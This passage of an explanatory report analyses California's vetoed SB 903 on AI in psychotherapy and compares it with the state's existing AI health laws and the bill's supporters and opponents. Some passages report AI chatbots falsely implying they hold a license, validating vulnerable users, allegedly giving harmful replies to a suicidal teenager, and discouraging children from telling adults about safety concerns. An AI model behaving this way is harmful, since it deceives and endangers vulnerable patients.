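| Employer allowed it | Appropriate and lawful use | Lawful deployment and directions to clinicians |
| Employer required it | Appropriate and lawful use, except for violations caused solely by parts outside the therapist's control | Lawful deployment and directions to clinicians |

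The amendments of 21 August added this protection. The June version had made clinicians responsible for a tool's legal compliance only if their employer had not selected, provided, directed or mandated its use. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had this condition removed so that everyone would be responsible for their own conduct and that of the people they supervised. Without the August protection, a therapist could have faced discipline for flaws in software that a hospital had imposed.

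The new paragraph ended with the rule that a clinician's required use of a tool "shall not be considered a cause of the violation." Without this rule, a board could nearly always have avoided the protection by arguing that the software was not the sole cause, since the violation would not have happened if the therapist had not used it.

### A hospital's video platform

Suppose a hospital requires its therapists to see patients through a video platform. After each session, the platform's AI sends patients advice on coping with their depression, and the therapists cannot read the messages in advance or stop them. Each message would have violated section 4989.84(b) because no licensed professional had approved it. The therapists would not have faced discipline under SB 903, because the hospital required the platform and they could not control the messages. The hospital would have been responsible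 for deploying the platform.

If the platform instead held each message until the therapist approved it, a therapist who approved a whole day's messages without reading them would have lost the protection. The software would have allowed a proper review, so the therapist's own conduct would have been a cause of the violation.

If the hospital had scheduled sessions so tightly that its therapists had only a few seconds per message, the protection probably would not have covered them. It applied to violations that resulted solely from an element of the AI tool, and a work schedule is not part of the tool. The therapists could have argued that the hospital had effectively prevented them from reviewing the messages, but the text gave them little support. The hospital might also have escaped blame by pointing to a written policy that told them to read everything. This gap was serious because clinicians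 who check AI drafts miss many errors even without such pressure.

The protection also applied only to enforcement "under this chapter." A patient could still have sued the therapist for malpractice, and a board could still have brought a case under the laws that already govern the therapist's profession, although such cases would have been difficult if the therapist had no control over the messages.

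### What the licensing boards could do

Section 4989.86 gave the "appropriate" health care licensing board or enforcement agency jurisdiction over violations. For a licensed therapist, this would usually have been the board that issued the license, which could have investigated a complaint and used its ordinary disciplinary powers. Boards could also have asked a court for an injunction or restraining order, and would have kept any other remedies they already had.

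The January version of SB 903 would have let the Department of Consumer Affairs investigate violations and impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 each, according to *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Reed Smith said the amount would have depended on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Illinois's law has a similar penalty. By April the penalty had been removed from SB 903, and the chapter set no fine of its own.

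A few violations might have been crimes. According to the digest, the bill would expand "the scope of existing crimes," but the digest does not specify what conduct would become criminal. Under existing law, it notes, violating the statutes for several mental health professions is a crime, and some breaches of psychotherapy confidentiality are misdemeanors if they cause a patient economic loss or personal injury. The new chapter did not itself make violations a crime, so a prosecutor would have had to rely on one of those other laws.

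The chapter also did not expressly allow patients to sue. By contrast, Padilla's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people harmed by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 903, a patient whose therapist secretly used AI to record a session could have complained to a board, but would have needed some other law to claim compensation. App users might have been able to use California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that violate other statutes. For example, someone who had paid for an illegally advertised "AI therapist" might have sought a refund.

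### A technology company without a license

A software company has no license that a board could revoke, so the board would have needed either a court order or its existing powers over unlicensed practice to act against the company.

Those existing powers are modest. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can issue citations that order people to stop practicing without a license and fine them up to $5,000. It can also order an unlicensed advertiser to withdraw an advertisement and disconnect the telephone number in it, but this remedy is better suited to a fake counselor with an office than to an app. A $5,000 fine might deter a hobbyist but would matter little to a large company. The board would also have had to show that the company was practicing or advertising without a license, which is uncertain when only a chatbot talks to users.

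SB 903 would have made an injunction easier to obtain. Because the advertising ban applied to any corporation, a board could have shown the court that a company advertised a companion chatbot as a therapist, without having to prove that the company practiced psychology. A company that ignored the order would have risked being held in contempt.

The main obstacle to enforcement was that someone had to bring the case. The Medical Board of California expected the bill to add only minor costs, which its existing budget could absorb, but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction. A board that regulates individual practitioners might hesitate to sue a company with far more money for lawyers.

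It was also unclear which licensing board would handle some complaints. The Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and by July they had resolved several of its concerns. For example, they had added educational psychologists and social work interns to the list of licensed professionals and deleted a confusing definition of "use of artificial intelligence." But the board still could not tell whether it, the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology or the Board of Registered Nursing would handle a complaint about a chatbot that offered therapy without claiming to belong to a particular profession.

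When it was unclear which agency should handle a complaint, such as one about an "AI therapist" app, the enrolled bill would have let the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, or someone the director designated, choose one. But the bill gave the chosen agency no additional money and no new way to penalize a company.

The board pointed out that it was also unclear who would have jurisdiction over an employer that required its staff to use AI unlawfully. Hospitals and health plans answer mainly to agencies outside the Department of Consumer Affairs, such as the Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates Kaiser's health plan. The bill's phrase "enforcement agency" could have included these agencies, but the director may not have had the power to make them take a case.

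The bill would also have let several boards adopt regulations, for example on how to document spoken consent, but it did not require them to agree. A psychologist and a clinical social worker at the same clinic could therefore have had different rules for the same software.

### What enforcement would have cost

The Board of Behavioral Sciences expected complaints about its licensees to rise by 5%, or 150 a year, and asked for one permanent half-time analyst to handle them. The estimate was speculative, since the board had received only a few complaints about AI in the previous year and reasoned that therapists were using it more. The board also wrote that it could not fully estimate the cost of pursuing employers or handling complaints with unclear jurisdiction, such as those about chatbots.

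The Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *Mental health professionals* (2026), called the cost to the boards "unknown, potentially significant." It expected that, besides conducting investigations, some boards would need to write regulations, which would be a one-time task. The committee analyzed the April version of the bill, but even after the later amendments it remained uncertain how many people would complain.

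The money would have come from the boards' special funds, which consist largely of fees from license holders. Therapists and doctors would therefore have paid for most of the enforcement against software companies, which would have paid no fee. This would have given the boards a reason to concentrate on complaints about their own licensees, which are also cheaper to investigate.

### Exemptions for clergy, training and research

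Section 4989.87 exempted religious counseling from the whole chapter, and the Board of Behavioral Sciences suggested that lawmakers reconsider how the bill defined it. The board was pursuing a narrower definition in another bill, AB 1598, which would have exempted clergy from the licensing laws only if they worked under a religious organization, charged no separate fee and did not diagnose or treat mental disorders. SB 903's exemption required the counseling to be explicitly faith-based and within the leader's religious duties, but it did not mention fees. A minister who charged for sessions could have used AI in them without following SB 903, even if the same minister needed a license under AB 1598. The board acknowledged that the definitions might reasonably differ, since SB 903 involved several boards.

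The chapter also exempted AI "used solely for training or simulation purposes." This would have covered, for example, a program that plays a depressed patient so that students can practice interviewing. No one receives treatment, so a professional has nothing to approve. The same program would have lost the exemption if it began coaching real patients.

The word "training" in SB 903's exemption could have caused disputes. If a university clinic had used AI to transcribe students' sessions with real patients, and used the transcripts only for teaching, a literal reading would have let it do so without the patients' consent. A board would probably have rejected this reading, because it would have defeated the consent rule for students' patients. A company might also have claimed that "training" includes training AI models, but the exemption's reference to simulation suggests that lawmakers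 meant the education of people.

Lawmakers added the research exemption after the April version, and it was in the bill by June. It used the definition of research in federal health privacy rules, which covers systematic investigations meant to contribute to general knowledge. The exemption applied only if an academic or nonprofit research institution conducted the work and followed the applicable federal or international rules on privacy and protecting human subjects.

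Under this exemption, a California university could have run a trial like Dartmouth's study of Therabot, which would otherwise have been much harder because staff did not approve the chatbot's messages in advance.

A company running its own trial would not have had that freedom, even if it followed the same rules for protecting participants. This could have made it hard for the maker of a new therapy chatbot to get the FDA clearance it needed to let the chatbot treat patients without a professional's approval. Clearance required evidence, and a trial in which a professional had to approve every message would not show how the chatbot performs alone. The company could have had a university or nonprofit institute conduct the research, or run the trial itself in another state.

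## What California law requires without SB 903

After the veto, eight main California statutes govern AI in mental health care. Five were in force by December 2026. AB 489 restricts AI that implies it has a health care license, SB 243 covers companion chatbots, AB 3030 covers AI-written messages to patients, SB 1120 covers insurers' coverage decisions, and the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act protects medical records. Newsom signed the other three in September 2026. AB 1979 and SB 503 regulate AI in hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from 1 January 2027. Most of SB 1119's protections for children who use companion chatbots start on 1 July 2027.

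None of these laws is specifically about AI in psychotherapy. The rules depend largely on who runs the software, so a hospital patient, a teenager on a role-play app and an adult who sees a psychologist in private practice have different protections.

### Chatbots that imply they have a license

AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 4999.8* (2026). It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system, including software companies that employ no clinicians. The enacted text, *Assembly Bill No. 489* (California Legislature, 2025), lets licensing boards enforce the state's existing restrictions on professional titles against them when a restricted term appears in an AI system's "advertising or functionality". It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice or care.

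"Functionality" in AB 489 most naturally includes what a chatbot tells its users. A company can violate the law if its chatbot claims to be a licensed psychologist, even if the company's advertisements never mention psychology. SB 903's advertising ban was less clear about claims a chatbot makes about itself.

The "Psychologist" character that CalMatters described in August 2026 was online seven months after AB 489 took effect. Its platform could argue that nobody would mistake a character labeled as fiction for a licensed professional. AB 489 has no exception for fiction or disclaimers, but a licensing board would still have to show that the character implied it was licensed.

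AB 489 does not prohibit AI from providing therapy. An app that advertises "AI therapy for depression, with no human involved," for example, does not imply that anyone has a license. *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, a post by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the law too broadly as regulating the provision of mental health care through companion AI.

Older laws might still apply to that app. California's psychology licensing law restricts using the word "psychotherapy" to describe services, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a separate law against advertising professional clinical counseling without a license. Using the word "therapy" alone is harder to challenge. SB 903's advertising ban would have made such a case much simpler.

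The licensing boards enforce AB 489 and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so even modest fines could add up if a chatbot repeats a false claim to thousands of users. But AB 489 sets no fine of its own, so the boards have to rely on the penalties in older licensing laws.

### Companion chatbots and suicidal users

SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, a law-firm update on JD Supra. The law applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to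 a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish details of it online. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If an adult tells a companion chatbot that they plan to kill themselves tonight, SB 243 requires the operator's protocol to provide for a referral to a crisis service. The law does not require the operator to alert its staff, contact emergency services or end the conversation. It is also unclear whether missing a single message violates the law, because the operator's duty is to maintain a protocol, and it could argue that its protocol was good but failed once.

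Referrals alone may not protect a user if the chatbot's other replies are harmful, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT's were. SB 243 also requires the protocol to prevent harmful content, but it sets no standard for how well the protocol must work.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report will give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describe the operator's protocols, but it will not show whether users got help. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress.

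SB 243 does not put any agency in charge of enforcing these duties. People injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Epstein Becker Green incorrectly describes this minimum as a maximum fine. Another 2025 law, AB 316, may help in such suits. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes it as removing a potential defense. Since January 2026, companies have not been able to argue that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

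SB 243 was the weaker of two companion chatbot bills that reached Newsom in 2025. The other, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the products were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might lead to a total ban for minors, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before it passed because they thought negotiations had weakened it.

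SB 903 would have changed little for a suicidal user of a companion chatbot. Its advertising ban might have stopped some people from mistaking companion chatbots for therapists, but the bill contained no crisis rules for them.

### New rules for children

SB 1119 goes much further than SB 243, but only for people under 18. Operators must determine users' ages with data from the operating system or app store, or else give every user most of the protections meant for children. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

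The enacted text posted on GovBuddy also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to be human, or discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern. The same requirement applies to a chatbot's attempts to diagnose or treat a child, with the narrow exception for medical devices.

These rules apply to what the chatbot tells a child, regardless of what the company advertises. A 17-year-old who asks a companion chatbot to treat their depression will therefore have a protection that SB 903 would not have provided, but a 19-year-old will have it only if the operator applies the children's rules to everyone.

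The rule on alerting parents does not always require an operator to tell them. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, which could be important evidence in a lawsuit.

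Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over violations of the main safety rules, and parents can sue on their behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. According to WilmerHale, SB 1119 was the only bill in its review of the session that created a new right for individuals to sue.

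The law also requires independent child safety audits, but the first are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Under the enacted text, operators submit a summary to the attorney general, who can obtain the full report only for cause, although Senator Steve Padilla's office said that operators would submit the findings.

SB 1119 also creates a gap in the rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for users an operator knows are minors. Those rules require the operator to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026. The replacement rules start six months later.

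Between those dates, children using companion chatbots will have fewer specific protections than they had in 2026. SB 243's suicide protocol will remain, as will its general rule against misleading people into thinking a chatbot is human. Companies can choose to keep the break reminders. SB 300, another Padilla bill to amend the same section, will not fill the gap. The Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), and the session has since ended.

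### AI-written messages from clinics

AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, as the National Law Review reported. It covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires these messages to disclose that AI generated them and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must come at the start of an email, throughout an online chat, and at both the start and end of a phone message.

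AB 3030 lets a clinic leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic's AI could therefore send a depressed patient advice on planning the week without a therapist reading it, as long as the message included the disclaimer and contact instructions. Under SB 903, a licensed professional would have had to approve the advice, unless the AI tool qualified for the exception for federally cleared products.

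AB 3030's definitions leave out many therapists. A "physician's office" is the office of a physician in solo practice, and a group practice must have at least two physicians. "Clinic" is broader and includes outpatient facilities that offer psychological treatment, so the law probably covers community mental health clinics. A psychologist or a marriage and family therapist who works alone probably falls outside these definitions and could send clients AI-written advice without labeling it.

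AB 1979 uses the same definitions and SB 503 uses very similar ones, so the gap will remain in 2027. SB 903 would have covered any individual or organization that provided psychotherapy services.

The state's health facility regulators enforce AB 3030 against licensed facilities and clinics, while the Medical Board of California and the Osteopathic Medical Board handle violations by physicians. The law gives no specific enforcement role to the boards that license psychologists and other therapists.

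### Clinical judgment after January 2027

AB 1979 is the new law closest to SB 903's review requirement. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed providers can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also prohibits these organizations from letting AI alone perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

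Earlier summaries describe a stricter version of AB 1979. In May, the bill required providers to ensure that they based no clinical decision solely on AI output (Medical Board of California, 2026). By August, it required them to take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgment (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). GovBuddy's summary of the law is also unreliable, because it lists a disclaimer requirement for AI messages that comes from AB 3030.

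The law does not require a clinician to make each decision, although Governor Newsom's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes it under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". If a therapist could reject any treatment plan the clinic's AI drafted but never opened the plans, the clinic could argue that it had preserved the therapist's ability to exercise judgment. Under SB 903, someone would have to review and approve each plan.

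The prohibition on AI acting independently is stronger. A clinic would probably violate it if its chatbot diagnosed patients with depression without involving a clinician, since diagnosing a mental disorder requires a license. But AB 1979 does not list the functions AI may not perform alone. A clinic would have to work out from the licensing laws whether ranking patients by urgency or detecting sadness in a voice requires a license. SB 903 named both triage and emotion detection.

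AB 1979 may be stricter in one respect than SB 903 would have been, because it has no exception for federally cleared chatbots. If only licensed people may legally treat depression through conversation, a clinic could violate AB 1979 by letting a cleared chatbot do it alone.

AB 1979 also prohibits using AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in clinical work that requires a license. In a 2025 complaint against Kaiser Permanente, the National Union of Healthcare Workers alleged that clerical staff read scripted questions over the telephone and an algorithm determined the referral. The prohibition could affect this process, but the union would have to show that the algorithm is AI and that the staff are doing work reserved for clinicians. The prohibition does not apply to trainees who use AI in a supervised program while working toward a license.

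Physicians who violate AB 1979 answer to their medical board. Other boards can seek an injunction to the extent that a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license. This wording partly supports the hospital and medical associations' argument that AI psychotherapy is already illegal, because it implies that an organization can practice without a license by using software. But this part of AB 1979 does not apply to a company that only sells an "AI therapist" app to the public, so a board would still have to use the older licensing laws against it.

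Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, a bill on the responsibilities of clinicians who use AI. Azra Bihorac writes on Nonalgorithmic that it addressed protection for clinicians who override AI recommendations. Newsom objected that its rules against retaliation would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. Without the bill, a therapist punished for rejecting an AI's advice will have to rely on general employment law. The therapist could also argue that an employer who punishes disagreement has not taken reasonable steps to preserve professional judgment.

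### Bias in clinical software

SB 503 addresses bias in clinical AI, which SB 903 did not. From 1 January 2027, it applies to AI that helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Developers of these systems, and the health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use them, must make reasonable efforts to identify which systems have a foreseeable risk of bias. Bias here means harm, such as worse care, that a person suffers because of a legally protected characteristic.

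If a system has such a risk, the developer must try to reduce it and give the clinic information about the training data, how the system was tested and how the clinic should monitor it. The clinic must monitor the system regularly and take reasonable steps against bias. For example, a depression-screening tool might underestimate symptoms in patients who answer in Spanish. The developer would have to disclose that risk if it was foreseeable, and the clinic would have to watch for it. The Stanford experiment in which language models showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia suggests another risk.

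Reed Smith expects clinics to welcome the information because developers are generally unwilling to provide it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) names no agency to enforce the law, although public prosecutors could probably enforce it under the state's unfair competition law. GovBuddy's summary mentions annual reports to a state department, but the enacted text does not require them.

### Insurers' decisions about therapy

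SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to health plans and disability insurers (which in California include health insurers) when they use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Fenwick, in *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, interprets the law as covering requests for care before, during or after treatment. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), AI may not deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified licensed professional must make that decision.

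If a therapist asks a health plan to cover 12 more sessions and the plan's AI recommends only four, the plan cannot refuse the other eight based on the AI's output alone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120*, the Department of Managed Health Care can fine health plans for violations, and the Insurance Commissioner can fine insurers.

SB 1120 probably does not cover Kaiser's online questionnaire for new patients, even though Kaiser is also an insurer, because patients fill it in before any provider has asked the plan to cover a treatment. SB 903 would have required a professional to approve AI triage at that stage.

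### Confidentiality and recordings

The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act limits how health care providers and health plans use medical information. It also generally requires an outside party that requests a patient's outpatient psychotherapy information to tell the patient and the provider in writing how it will use the information and how long it will keep it.

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act already treats some mental health apps as health care providers for privacy purposes. An app or website qualifies if it markets itself as facilitating mental health services, collects information about users' diagnosed or inferred disorders, and uses that information to facilitate the services. A therapy chatbot sold as a way to manage depression would probably meet this test, but meeting it would not license the company to treat anyone.

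AB 1979 adds "health care chatbots" from January 2027. These are generative AI systems that their makers market as facilitating or supporting health services and that use people's health information for this purpose. The health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 could qualify. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations about depression probably do not, because OpenAI markets ChatGPT for many uses. A companion chatbot marketed only for friendship is also outside the definition, even if its users reveal a lot about their mental health.

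The new definition of chatbot information includes information about "wellness," but AB 1979 did not add wellness information to the act's definition of medical information. A conversation about a diagnosed anxiety disorder clearly concerns a mental condition, so the act should protect it. It is less certain whether the act protects a conversation about ordinary stress.

Some violations of the act are misdemeanors. Patients can also sue, and they can recover $1,000 without proving a loss if a company negligently releases their information. SB 903 would mainly have given the licensing boards another way to enforce the act.

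Another privacy law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, matters more for AI note-takers. It makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and a person who is secretly recorded can sue for at least $5,000. So a therapist already needs consent to use AI to record a session. According to WilmerHale, a 2026 law, SB 690, ended private suits under the act's provisions on tools that log the source and destination of communications. Those provisions do not concern recorded conversations.

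The recording law has a looser consent requirement than SB 903. A court may infer consent if a patient hears that the session is being recorded and keeps talking. The therapist also does not have to explain that AI will produce a transcript or what the transcript is for. SB 903 would have required that explanation, an explicit agreement and a note of that agreement in the record.

### Six situations compared

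The table shows the main rules as of December 2026, along with changes already due in 2027.

| Situation | What the law requires | What SB 903 would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims to be a psychologist | AB 489 prohibits AI from implying that it has a license. | Little. A board could also have used the advertising ban if a companion chatbot was offering psychotherapy. |
| A company advertises a companion chatbot as therapy without claiming a license | AB 489 probably does not apply. Older licensing laws might, especially if the advertisement uses a restricted word such as "psychotherapy". | It would have prohibited the advertisement. |
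| AI records and transcribes a therapy session | Everyone in the session must consent to the recording. Medical privacy law limits how the provider can use the transcript. | The provider would have had to explain the use of AI and its purpose, then obtain and document explicit consent. |
| AI triages patients at a clinic | From January 2027, AI may not independently perform functions reserved for licensed people. AB 1979 does not specify whether triage is one. | A licensed professional would have had to review and approve AI triage. |
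| AI writes a treatment plan | The clinician must meet the usual standard of care. From January 2027, clinics and doctors' practices must also take reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's independent judgment. | A licensed professional would have had to review and approve the plan, including in a therapist's private practice. |
| A user tells a companion chatbot that they are suicidal | The operator must maintain a suicide protocol that includes referral to a crisis service. Stronger rules for children start in July 2027. | Almost nothing. |

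## Who supported and opposed the bill, and why

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 52 supporters and seven opponents of SB 903 in its final analysis, based on positions checked on 1 October 2026. The supporters were mainly professional associations, labor unions and organizations that provide mental health care. The opponents were the technology trade group TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, the telehealth companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare, and the telehealth lobbying group ATA Action.

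That analysis and some earlier ones name the California Board of Psychology as a co-sponsor, while Padilla's office names the California Psychological Association instead. The analyses are probably wrong, since the Senate privacy committee listed the board only as a supporter. The two bodies have different interests, because the association represents psychologists and the board is the state agency that regulates them.

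### Safety and accountability

The associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists argued that software lacks abilities that patients' safety depends on. In April they told the Senate privacy committee that AI cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians learn to detect. When the bill passed, Joy Alafia, who directs the family therapists' association, said in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that chatbots can worsen psychotic episodes or simply validate clients who need guidance. CalMatters reported that Le Ondra Clark Harvey, chief executive of the California Behavioral Health Association, told lawmakers that the difference between a clinician and an automated response "can be life altering".

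The Stanford tests of how chatbots answer people in crisis support this argument, at least for the older models tested. But the argument mainly concerns software that talks to patients without a clinician involved. It is a weaker reason to restrict software that drafts a treatment plan for a clinician, who can still look for cues the software missed.

The two associations also argued that AI cannot be accountable for care the way a licensed clinician is. Benjamin Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers called the bill's principle "meaningful human oversight". The accountability argument would still apply if chatbots became as good as therapists, because some would still make mistakes and their users would need someone to hold responsible. But a state could also provide accountability by making companies liable for harm, as California's 2025 companion chatbot law partly does.

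A January 2025 advisory from Attorney General Rob Bonta, quoted in the Assembly's floor analysis, gives some support to the hospital and medical associations' reply that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI. Bonta wrote that only humans hold medical licenses in California and that the law does not allow anyone to delegate the practice of medicine to AI. But the advisory is only the attorney general's interpretation, and the quoted passage is about medicine, not psychology.

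### Misleading claims

Supporters worried that people would mistake chatbots for qualified therapists. In May, Alafia said in a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that the bill would especially protect vulnerable people from this mistake. Clinicians made a similar argument in a Change.org petition, *Californians, Create Safeguards Against Chatbot Therapists! SB 903*, and also cited privacy and the risk of incorrect recommendations.

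Opponents hardly contested this argument. The letters that the legislative analyses quote concentrate on tools for clinicians.

Stephanie Levitt, a licensed therapist, is a co-founder of AI Powered Therapist, a platform that helps people work through worrying thoughts and interpret stressful text messages. She told Vargas (2026), in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits*, that it supports people between therapy sessions and does not replace a therapist. Its name suggests that it does, so if the platform counted as a companion chatbot, the bill's advertising ban might have required Levitt to rename it, even if it worked exactly as she described.

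### State boards and consumer groups

Some, but not all, of the boards that would have enforced SB 903 supported it. The Board of Psychology supported it because it thought the bill gave psychologists clear rules on disclosure and consent and ensured that patients would know when AI was involved in their care. The Board of Registered Nursing and the Osteopathic Medical Board also supported the bill.

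The Medical Board of California was neutral on the April version and still listed as neutral on the July version. In comments to the Senate business committee in April, it called the language on detecting emotions unclear and possibly unnecessary. It also thought the definition of psychotherapy services was too broad because it included prescribing medication. The board suggested an American Psychological Association definition limited to services that work mainly through communication and interaction. The enrolled bill did not adopt that definition.

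The California Board of Behavioral Sciences adopted a position of "support if amended" on 8 May. It asked lawmakers to require written consent to AI recording, which would have made the bill stricter. It also suggested explicitly allowing apps that teach therapy skills, which would have loosened it. Lawmakers met several of the board's other requests, but the final Senate analysis does not list it as a supporter.

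Several consumer, patient and parent groups supported SB 903, including Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Mental Health America of California and the California State PTA. The analyses list their positions but don't quote their reasons. No listed organization opposed the bill for being too weak.

### What the opponents objected to

The hospital and medical associations were on the opposition list by 20 April. They wrote that the bill failed to distinguish clearly between administrative tools, software that supports clinical decisions and systems that act on their own, so clinicians who were unsure what the law allowed might avoid useful tools. This was a fair criticism of the April version. In its analysis, the Senate business committee pointed out that one section let providers use AI for triage with a patient's consent, while another prohibited AI from doing triage at all.

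The two associations also warned that requirements to disclose, document or validate AI tools would take time away from patients and contribute to burnout. This objection was weaker because the April version did not set out any procedure for validating a tool, though it would have required clinicians to document a patient's consent to AI recording.

TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce focused on software that patients use between sessions, such as guided journals and goal trackers. The bill's April version counted "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress as psychotherapeutic communication. It could have prohibited an AI journal from telling a patient "That sounds hard," unless the journal qualified for an exception for low-risk tools.

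By July, lawmakers had dropped emotional support from the definition's examples and excluded general wellness education. The amended bill would probably have allowed a journal that prompted patients to record what had gone well that day, but it would still have required a professional's approval for one that responded to an entry about depression with a treatment exercise.

ATA Action and Teladoc objected to the bill's limits on detecting emotions. ATA Action wrote that tools that detect emotions help clinicians check on patients between sessions and follow their moods over time. Teladoc argued that the limits conflicted with SB 243, Padilla's earlier law, because a companion chatbot must recognize suicidal thoughts before it can refer a user to a crisis service.

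Teladoc had found a real but narrow conflict between the two rules. SB 903's limits applied to AI used in connection with psychotherapy or screening, so an ordinary companion app would not have faced both rules, but a clinic that gave its patients a companion chatbot might have. Under the enrolled bill, the clinic would have needed a professional's approval for the chatbot to detect a patient's mental state, and a suicidal patient could not safely wait for that approval.

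The opponents obtained many of the changes they had asked for, as the table shows.

| Opponent | Request or objection | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| ATA Action | Make an exception for products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration | Allowed cleared products to communicate therapeutically with patients without a professional's approval |
| Hospital and medical associations | Allow research on AI tools for mental health | Exempted research by academic and nonprofit institutions |
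| Hospital and medical associations | Stop restricting AI screening and scheduling tools | Exempted scheduling and the scoring of questionnaires, but required approval for triage |
| TechNet and Chamber of Commerce | Remove the broad ban on training AI with therapy data | Prohibited only training that was inconsistent with other laws |
| TechNet and Chamber of Commerce | Let clinicians use AI between sessions while remaining responsible for care | Required a professional's approval if the AI communicated therapeutically with patients |
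| Teladoc Health | Let clinicians decide which AI tools are appropriate | Let them choose, but required approval for the five listed acts |

### Did any opponent drop its opposition?

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed all seven groups as "oppose unless amended", which means that they would have accepted a sufficiently different bill. The California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026) gives the same position for the association in May. All seven were still on the opposition list after the amendments of 21 August.

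The opponents on the final list may not all have studied the enrolled bill and still objected to it. According to the analysis, they argued that clinicians should be able to use AI under their own judgment and oversight, "not merely for background support functions". ATA Action had used similar wording in April.

That complaint was partly out of date. The April version had banned AI from performing triage or detecting emotions during psychotherapy, even with a clinician's approval, but the enrolled bill allowed both if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. The two sides still disagreed about how closely the professional should have to supervise the AI. Opponents wanted the clinician to have general responsibility for a tool, while supporters wanted a professional to approve what it did.

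The supporters' arguments also described an outdated version of the bill. In the letter that the Assembly committee quoted in July, the psychologists and family therapists wrote that the bill would prohibit anyone from providing psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. The committee was considering the June version, which had already replaced that general prohibition with narrower rules.

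### The AI companies' silence

Neither CalMatters' legislative database nor the Legislature's analyses list OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta or Anthropic as supporters or opponents. Their absence is surprising because lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI had given the bill much of its urgency. But the bill's main rules were for providers of psychotherapy, so these companies had less at stake than the telehealth companies. They may also have relied on TechNet to represent the industry. Their absence does not show that they had no view, since a company can talk to legislators without taking a public position.

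Wysa and the makers of TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist" are also missing from the lists, although the sponsors had named all three products as examples of the problem. The companies with the most to lose from the advertising ban did not publicly oppose the bill.

### Would the limits have protected patients or left them without help?

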